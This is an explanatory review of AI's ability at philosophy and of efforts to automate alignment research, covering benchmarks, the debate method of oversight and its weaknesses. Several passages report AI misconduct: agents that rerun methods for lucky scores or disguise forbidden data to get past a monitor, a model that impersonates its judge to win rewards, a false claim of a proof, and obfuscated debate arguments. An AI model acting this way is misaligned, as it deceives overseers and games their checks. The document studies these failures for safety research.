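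Models are much less divided. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, describes how this has changed. In December 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models, and those better at decision theory, were more likely to take one box. By June 2025 every model in another user's test did so. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test on models from early 2026, with similar results. (A "thirder" favours the answer "one third" in a separate puzzle about probability.)

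The correlation with ability could mean that better reasoners see why taking one box is right. But the models may agree partly because they learned from much the same text. Their answer to the Smoking Lesion problem also raises doubts. In that problem, a defect in the body causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm, and the models choose to smoke. Reasoning only from what an action causes supports smoking, but it also supports taking both boxes. Reasoning from what an action is evidence for supports taking one box but seems to count against smoking. Some newer theories recommend both taking one box and smoking, so the models might be applying one of those, or they might be repeating the most popular answer to each puzzle.

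### Can models produce philosophy?

Producing a good argument is a different skill from judging one. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, describes work comparing texts by GPT-3, an early model, with those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The review says the imitation was convincing, particularly to non-specialists, but professionals noticed subtle differences. Imitating a philosopher's published views is some evidence of understanding them, but it doesn't add to them.

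Cooper and colleagues found that model-written critiques in the dataset occasionally made a correct point and then included something that suggested the model had not understood it. This made some critiques hard to rate, because raters could easily read a better argument into them than was there.

The most detailed account of a philosopher using AI comes from Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2026, he described using ChatGPT Pro to develop a new theory of population ethics. On this theory, which he calls the Saturation View, each additional life adds less value the more it resembles lives that already exist. As a simple illustration, suppose the first life of some kind adds 1 unit of value and each further copy adds half as much as the one before. The total then stays below

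$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 2,$$

however many copies there are. MacAskill also assumes that lives barely worth living make up only a small part of the range of possible lives. No number of them can then outweigh a large and varied population of excellent lives, so the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion.

MacAskill had the central idea himself, at least a year and a half before his interview with Wiblin. He could state a rough version that treated kinds of life as separate categories, but he wanted one in which they shade into each other, and he lacked the mathematics for it. The model supplied that mathematics, including one definition he considered really good. It sometimes worked for over an hour on one request, and MacAskill spent $1,000 on it in his busiest month.

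It also made serious mistakes. It told his collaborator Christian Tarsney that it had proved a conjecture when it had not. Some of its proofs assumed something very close to what they were supposed to prove, and it might define a term one way on page three and another on page eight. MacAskill used several models to check the work, but he still had to develop a feel for when to distrust them.

In April 2026, MacAskill published Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a draft presented as a first attempt. AI helped produce the theory in it, which is new, but the draft can't show whether the theory is good. MacAskill argues only that it is the best option for people who reject simply adding up everyone's welfare. He thinks its least attractive implication is that, if similar bad lives also count for less and less, adding more victims to a vast number of similar ones hardly makes things worse. Cosmos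 Institute's critical essay *Optimization and its Discontents* points out that the theory needs a map of how similar different experiences are, and that MacAskill fits this map to moral intuitions instead of independent facts. AI can work out what follows from such a map, but people would still disagree about the intuitions.

MacAskill thinks AI could make philosophers two to four times as productive, at least in the more formal parts of philosophy. This is one enthusiast's impression, and he calls his own project, in population ethics, close to a best case. Population ethics has precise problems and a large literature, and few mathematicians have worked on it, so a model's mathematical training is unusually useful there. This fits the benchmarks, where training on mathematics seems to help with philosophy that resembles mathematics. There is much less evidence that it helps with weighing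 arguments.

Models can also help by generating objections, which is less dramatic but may be useful to more philosophers. When MacAskill asked a model for as many objections to a view as it could find, it gave him about 20. Most were worthless, but one was very good. A reliable AI judge would make this method much faster. If the judge passed 90% of good objections and rejected 90% of bad ones, a philosopher would have to read about three of the 20, with a 10% chance of missing the good one. If both figures were 75%, the philosopher would have to read five or six, with a 25% chance of missing it.

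Philosophers disagree about whether to use AI in research. Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) quotes Dan Kaufman, who says that several academic philosophers have openly embraced AI over the past year and that many colleagues sympathise but feel a need to make excuses for it. Such debate shows that some philosophers use AI, but not how much it helps them.

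MacAskill found AI much less dependable for macrostrategy, the study of large questions about humanity's future, including how to prepare for advanced AI. It could supply examples and facts from unfamiliar fields, but its answers to difficult questions reminded him of a management consultant or a school essay. He thinks models can't really recognize good work in this area, and he sees a clear difference between topics with an existing literature and those without one. Many conceptual questions about AI are too new to have much literature.

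## How far has AI automated alignment research?

AI agents can now do some alignment research with little human help, as long as they can measure their success on a benchmark. There is less evidence about work that takes human judgment to evaluate, such as deciding which research is worth doing, and the results so far are weak.

### Fixing failures that benchmarks can measure

Sycophancy is a familiar failure of language models in which a user states a false belief and the model goes along with it. Public benchmarks measure how often this happens, so an agent can change how a model is trained, check the score and try again.

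Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), gave this job to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations, invented facts and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that still had plenty of room to improve. A run went as follows:

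1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also built on Claude, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
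5. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and started again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. The geometric mean of $n$ numbers is the $n$th root of their product. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not do well by neglecting one benchmark.

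For all ten failures, the leading method beat the original model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all simulated conversations in which another model tried to provoke it.

For comparison, the team asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

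The comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not see their scores and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether we compare them with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and that six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

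Human ideas didn't seem to help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each and 30 without any, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

People had already done the conceptual part of this work. Whoever designed the privacy benchmarks, for example, had decided when a model should share personal information, and the agents only had to raise the scores. Raising the scores can weaken abilities they don't measure. All ten winning methods lowered the model's measured ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The team's capability check passed these methods because it used only 200 test prompts, too few to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

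The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In a few, the agent tried to disguise forbidden training data so that the monitor would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported method.

The team also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to what AI companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of simulated conversation used to calculate the final score. In the experiments with small models, those conversations were a separate test.

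### Choosing the next experiment

An agent that can run only a few experiments has to choose them more carefully than one that can run 150. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret their results, while a separate coding agent ran them, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison.

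Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. They then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{expert's computing time}}{\text{model's computing time}}$$

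A model that needs 20 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40 has an efficiency of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 across seven tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and refused to attempt an eighth. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt.

The best models' efficiency, or how quickly they reach good results, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

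Every task came with a quick and reliable score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real. The experts could also see the score, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not have required much invention.

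TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) seems to point the other way. It compares proposals that models wrote from the AI literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models came close on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. However, the test rewards proposals for resembling what researchers did, so a model that proposed a better approach nobody tried would score lower.

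### Judging proposals without a score

Safety researchers have to choose projects before they have any results. For example, a team might have to decide whether to spend the next four months testing if an AI can learn to evade a monitoring system by noticing the delays the system causes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make such choices the way experienced researchers do.

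Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Two proposals became a test item if one researcher was strongly confident in both ratings after the discussion and the ratings differed by at least two points. A limit on how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs.

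Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do by comparing these preferences with the ratings of the two researchers who had not been part of that discussion. The ratings matched the preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the other 18 models did no better than chance.

With 92 pairs, these figures are imprecise. The standard error for someone who guesses is

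$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 5.2 \text{ percentage points},$$

so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, there would have been roughly a 40% chance that at least one of them reached 60%. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, which makes the scores less certain still. The human estimate has a margin of about nine points either way.

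Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think, and by a similar amount when it rated proposals one at a time. It also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved their scores on these same-question pairs by 17 points.

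But newer models did not improve on its result. Several released after Fable 5 scored near chance, and the lowest score of any model in the test was about 41%. A score below 50% could be bad luck, or the model could consistently favor features of a proposal that the researchers disliked.

The researchers' own judgements were hasty. They had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough time and information to reach a considered opinion. Another pointed out that only the researchers could discuss their ratings. One of the benchmark's developers replied that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed a proposal.

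Discussion alone did not raise agreement between researchers, which was 53% beforehand and 49% across all the revised ratings. Agreement rose to 68% only among ratings given with strong confidence, and to 77% when the team also required a large difference between the two scores. The benchmark therefore contains the cases that people found easiest.

Some disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal (17%). In 23% of cases the researchers predicted different results, for example disagreeing about how widely a technique would work. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about results, but not how much weight to give a project's importance relative to its novelty.

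Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE to see which were worth doing, so its labels record only what the raters agreed on. A model with better judgement than the raters would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. In TasteVal, a better result could show that a model was right to disagree with the experts.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, although it led Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index. Judging a research plan may require different skills from judging a philosophical critique, because a plan's value depends partly on predictions about what the research will find. Or TASTE may be too small and noisy to detect the skill the index measures.

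### Carlsmith's two-step plan

Carlsmith proposes starting with AI's strength in measurable research, by automating the alignment research that people can check with experiments or mathematics. The automated researchers would then develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research, which is harder to judge, so that people can safely automate that too.

Suppose developers want an AI's opinion on whether their safety methods will still work on much more capable systems. They can't check the opinion directly, but they can study what makes an AI's opinions reliable. They might train several AIs in different ways on questions that people can grade, then test them on harder questions whose answers only the experimenters know. If one kind of training consistently produced careful and honest answers there, developers would have some reason to trust that training on questions nobody can grade.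 These are ordinary experiments, and automated researchers could run many of them.

Automated researchers could also work on tools that help people judge an AI's arguments, or on ways to read a model's internal computations. People could keep some responsibility by letting the research continue and intervening when they saw a problem.

Carlsmith is optimistic about the first step because people have been fairly good at telling sound work from unsound in ordinary science. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, because it makes other kinds of work hard to automate too. But they might solve it too late, after AI has sped up the development of more capable systems. Alignment is also a young field with few examples of good research to train on, and an AI with aims of its own could sabotage its work or hold back its best ideas.

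Carlsmith doesn't know how much evaluation can improve, and finds it hard to imagine AI assistance that would let average online crowd workers judge new research in string theory. Experts judging the work of much more capable AIs could be in a similar position.

### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues argue that a plan of this sort could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them. Before releasing a new system, developers need an overall estimate of how likely it is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues focus on this estimate, which requires somebody to judge what many indirect results imply. People are unreliable at this, and training AIs on human judgements would pass on the same faults.

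Science often recovers from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, but later experiments and theory led the field to abandon the idea. With alignment, however, people might not discover a mistake until after developers had released a dangerous system.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research may be harder to detect:

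1. Training rewards AIs for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss.
2. AIs can make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is a test.
3. Copies of an AI have the same training and the same internal numbers, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
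4. AIs can produce far more research than people can. The more studies an assessment relies on, the harder it is to see how they depend on one another.
5. Safety arguments about very advanced AI may be too difficult for people to follow.

Some evidence already supports the first and third reasons. In Chen and colleagues' study, one agent planned to emphasise how general its training data was so that the monitor would not notice that the data resembled a benchmark. The team could see this because the agent wrote the plan in its reasoning. A future agent might not write such a plan down, or might produce work that looks better than it is without planning to mislead.

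The agents in that study also proposed similar ideas, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. Claude models did the research, checked the code, and both conducted and judged the simulated conversations, so a blind spot they share could have affected every stage. Public benchmarks provided a partly independent check, but that check would not be available for a question such as what counts as manipulation.

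### When the evidence fails together

Shared mistakes matter because people often trust a conclusion more when several studies support it. As an illustration, suppose three studies each find that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. But if all three rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and nothing else can go wrong, they are all wrong together 10% of the time. The second and third studies have then added nothing.

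Real studies probably fall somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the chance that the shared assumption is false, and $e$ the chance that a study goes wrong for its own reasons when the assumption is true. The chance that all $n$ studies are wrong is

$$c + (1 - c)\,e^n.$$

If $c$ is 5% and $e$ is about 5.3%, each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong. All three are wrong about 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often as if they were independent. With ten studies, the chance that all are wrong is still about 5%, but someone who assumed they were independent would calculate one in ten billion.

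This limits what a large AI workforce can contribute. Extra studies reduce the second term, which is already tiny, and leave $c$ unchanged. To reduce $c$, researchers have to examine the assumption or find evidence that doesn't depend on it.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find little risk of scheming in a new system. If every paper assumes the same theory of how AI agents behave, the risk could be much higher than it would seem to someone who treats the papers as independent evidence. Having an AI pick out the few most important papers doesn't solve the problem, because people would then have to trust its choice.

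A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' paper discussed flagging the assumptions and resources that different projects share. If three projects use the same dataset, a fault in it undermines all three. Flagging would help more with datasets, which are easy to list, than with assumptions nobody has noticed, like the one behind John Wentworth's conflicting neurotransmitter measurements. Finding such assumptions is conceptual work, so Carlsmith's second step needs some of the ability it is meant to help people trust.

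### Has the second step begun?

An earlier experiment that Anthropic mentions comes closest to testing the second step. In it, Claude looked for ways to use weak AI models as teachers for stronger ones. This was research on evaluation itself, because people may one day have to supervise AIs more capable than they are. But human researchers had devised the measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues warn that once AIs start to devise such measures, a flaw in one will spread to all the research that optimises for it.

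A better test would use questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Automated researchers would develop a method of evaluation, non-experts would use it to judge AI's answers, and experts would then check those judgements. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments like this, as well as tests on research projects that finished too recently for a model to have learned the outcome. If the method greatly improved non-experts' judgements, that would be better evidence for the plan than higher scores on sycophancy benchmarks. It would still not show that the method works on questions that experts can't answer.

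The results from TASTE are also relevant to the first step, because its proposals are for experimental research. If models can't identify which experiments are worth doing, people will have to keep choosing topics even in the part of alignment research that is easiest to automate. This may not slow the work much, since choosing a topic takes far less time than doing the research.

Automation could help conceptual research by giving people more time for it. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests that researchers who delegate measurable tasks could spend more time working out what might go wrong and what to measure. If AI took over all the experiments, someone who now spends 70% of the week on experiments and 30% on these questions would have more than three times as long for the questions, though checking the AI's work would use up some of that time.

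*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment research may not keep pace with research that makes AI more capable. Wei Dai suggests the same. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would slow testing. If each test took a week and a researcher needed its result to design the next, they could run about 50 a year. By comparison, five agents in the small-model experiments tried roughly 150 methods in two days.

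## How could philosophical progress be verified without an answer key?

No test can settle a question such as what counts as manipulation, whereas an engineering test gives a result even if it takes a week. People who want to rely on an AI's answer to such a question therefore need some other reason to trust it. Most proposals for providing that reason require people, or weaker AIs, to recognise good philosophy that they couldn't have produced themselves.

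### Is good philosophy easier to recognise than to produce?

In many fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large primes, but recovering the primes from the product may take years of computing. Researchers call this difference the generation-evaluation gap.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophy has such a gap too, because it is easier to see that Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to do it at his level. That seems right, but readers mostly recognise his skill. Philosophers who rank Parfit among the best of the last century still disagree about whether his conclusions are true.

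Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, is less confident. He has written that evaluation is often much harder in philosophy than in technical research, and that he isn't sure evaluating philosophy is always easier than generating it. He can easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that persuades people and is very hard to refute. It is harder to do that with false claims about mathematics, algorithms or data.

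Wei Dai replied that an attempt to train AI in philosophy could work, clearly fail, or appear to work while persuasive but wrong arguments fooled everyone. Dai suggested training AI simultaneously on all the kinds of reasoning that alignment research needs, so that people would notice early if philosophy was lagging. This would give warning if the training clearly failed, but not if it only appeared to work.

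In another online discussion, a participant compared philosophy with chess, where checking that a move is the best is no easier than finding it, since both require working through the replies, the replies to those replies, and so on. Philosophy may be similar, because an argument is good only if every objection to it can be answered, including objections to the answers. Someone else objected that a move justified only by an exhaustive search isn't knowledge anyone can build on, and asked for an example of useful knowledge that isn't far easier to check than to acquire. There seem to be few examples in science and mathematics. Looking for one in philosophy is hard because philosophers disagree about which of their results are knowledge.

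The chess comparison also explains John Wentworth's observation that people can usually check an objection an AI raises, but not its claim that there are no others. One good reply is enough to refute a chess move, but showing that there isn't one means considering every possible reply.

### Debate between AI systems

A beginner who can't judge a move can still watch two strong players continue the game and see who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using AI in a similar way on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly:

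1. Two AI systems, which may be copies of one model, receive a question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday, and a judge will decide who is right. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a statement the judge can settle and the losing side has nothing more to say. It doesn't stop when the judge first feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before hearing about the passport.

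Debate is one way to deal with missing objections. Bob earns a reward for finding a flaw in Alice's answer, so if he is as capable as she is and finds none, that is some evidence that there isn't one. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

Their theoretical result replaces the human judge with a fast computer program, $H$, that reads the question $q$ and the debaters' statements. Alice wins with perfect play if

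$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

In words, Alice can open with a statement $x_0$ and then answer whatever Bob says at each turn, so that the program eventually declares her the winner. Such a program can judge debates about any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an extremely long time. If the program could only check one AI's answer, without an opponent, it could only handle problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

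For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below $2^{30}$ (about a billion) and how many fall in each half of that range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 30 additions and one primality test instead of a billion tests. If all of Alice's counts are correct, Bob has no false count to point to.

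Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with $s$ steps, the judge needs at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits of information, or 23 bits for about a million steps. If something similar were possible in philosophy, human checking might slow conceptual work much less. But the proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a question whose right answer follows from a known calculation.

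All of these debates end with something the judge can settle, such as whether a number is prime. Some philosophical disputes do too. The objection to the first premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs turned on whether the premise is a moral claim or only a report that she believes one, and a careful reader can see which. But a debate about whether the mind is physical may end with the question of whether zombies are possible, and judges will favour whichever side matches their own view on that. The debate would still show the judges exactly where they disagree, but the verdict would depend on an intuition that neither debater could test.

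### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people played the AI debaters. They prevented several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. One tactic was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, which wouldn't know how the debate had gone since.

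They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater knows how to find. Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. An honest debater can show with a standard test that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without learning something about the secret factors.

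Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than the test. But as far as they could tell, they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they had been studying. A dishonest debater supports their answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim the same way, and so on.

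Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge checks 20 at random. The judge has only a 2% chance of finding the error. Otherwise, the argument looks the same as a sound one. The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Philosophers often reject an argument because they can't believe its conclusion, without agreeing on which premise is false. Errors can go unnoticed for a long time even in short arguments. For example, nobody noticed the inconsistency in Gödel's ontological argument for about forty years.

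*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate in which the debater with the right answer has the advantage even when its computing time is limited. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short while a version that people can judge is too long for the AI to write out. The debaters then have to break the question into parts and explore only some of them, which leaves room for obfuscation.

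*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. An honest estimator can then beat a dishonest prover on average, with a similar amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

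An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps isn't stable. If the estimator lowers each step from 100% to 99.9% and treats them as independent, the conclusion falls to

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

The method rejects such arguments whether or not their conclusions are true, because it can't tell the good ones from the bad. That is the safer mistake, but it could be a serious one in philosophy, where a long argument usually fails if any premise does. An honest AI would have to find a more robust argument for the same conclusion, perhaps one with several independent lines of support.

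### Do the experiments reach questions without answers?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on human judges who knew little about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life", each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer and took questions.

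People who read a debate still chose the wrong one of two answers about 42% of the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop may be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate helped people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately than a single AI adviser did. But people who already held mainstream beliefs gained the most. In philosophy, it is often unclear which view is mainstream.

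Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method, which is closer to debate's original purpose. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's votes set the reward, and the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

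Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that pretended to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. Its rewards went on rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model earned rewards for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed about as accurate as before and the model's accuracy held up. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

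$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak. Where nobody has the answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

In early trials, the critic also learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, until the team limited its critiques to 150 words. It learned to quibble about the wording of problems too, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles seldom persuaded the judge in this experiment, but they might be more persuasive in philosophy, where debates are often about the meaning of a word. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects without verifiable answers.

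Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, did use questions without known answers. They collected 300 of them, mostly moral dilemmas, and recorded each model's view. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145. They then described to each model a judge likely to hold the opposite view, and asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge was likely to favor.

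The models were more persuasive when they defended their own views. But when another model compared their arguments directly, it rated the ones they had made against their own views as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Because the questions had no answer key, the researchers could not calculate the judge's accuracy or tell whether the debate verdicts or the quality ratings were the better guide to the truth. The experiment shows how models argue about moral questions, but not whether debate leads anyone to better answers.

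### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog proposes training AIs to surpass human philosophers in steps. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to train AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. At each step, the graders should reward skill rather than agreement with their own views, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion can still be evidence of bad reasoning.

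The plan works only if every generation can recognise philosophy better than its own. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of producing an AI that really is a better philosopher, and not just one that its judges like more. If the errors are independent and nobody ever corrects them, the chance that all ten steps succeed is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

To have a 90% chance of reaching the tenth step without an error, each step would need to be about 99% reliable.

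Correction would help a great deal. Suppose that once the ladder has gone wrong, each new generation has a 20% chance of noticing the mistake and putting it right. After ten steps the chance of being on the right track is then about 81%, and with further steps it levels off at

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.05} = 80\%.$$

A later generation of AI systems could find an old mistake in mathematics by running the proof through a proof assistant, but to find one in philosophy, it would have to disagree with the standards that its judges had trained into it. If a mistake makes later judges less likely to notice it, the chance of correcting it could be close to zero.

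Kenton and colleagues' experiment resembles one step of such a ladder. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, but with a critic's help it trained a model that solved 74.7%. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the model learned to fool it faster, though an extra round of debate partly offset this. The researchers think using one generation of models to judge the next is a natural way to develop AI. Companies might therefore use something like this ladder whether or not anyone has shown that it works for philosophy.

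Bentham's Bulldog argues that the ability to recognise better work exists in many fields, so it would be a bit surprising if it stopped abruptly at some level of philosophical skill. It could also fade gradually. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2025 study of four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but in all four games success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger.

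Fin Moorhouse discussed the ladder with Bentham's Bulldog on a podcast. According to Forethought's summary, he doubts that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. They also discussed whether people could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy, since the work would be beyond their own level.

Another danger they discussed is that judges might mark down moral reasoning because its conclusions seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. Good moral arguments have often seemed weird at first. Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing homosexual acts but never published it. Judges of that time, even if they were trying to grade only his reasoning, might well have decided it was flawed. A ladder that started with them could have trained such arguments out of later generations.

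### Carl Shulman's proposal

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, has a proposal that relies less on anyone's judgement of philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different rules of reasoning, or "epistemic constitutions". One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles even when they conflict with those intuitions. Developers would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and put the philosophical questions to those that did best, or to a mixture of them.

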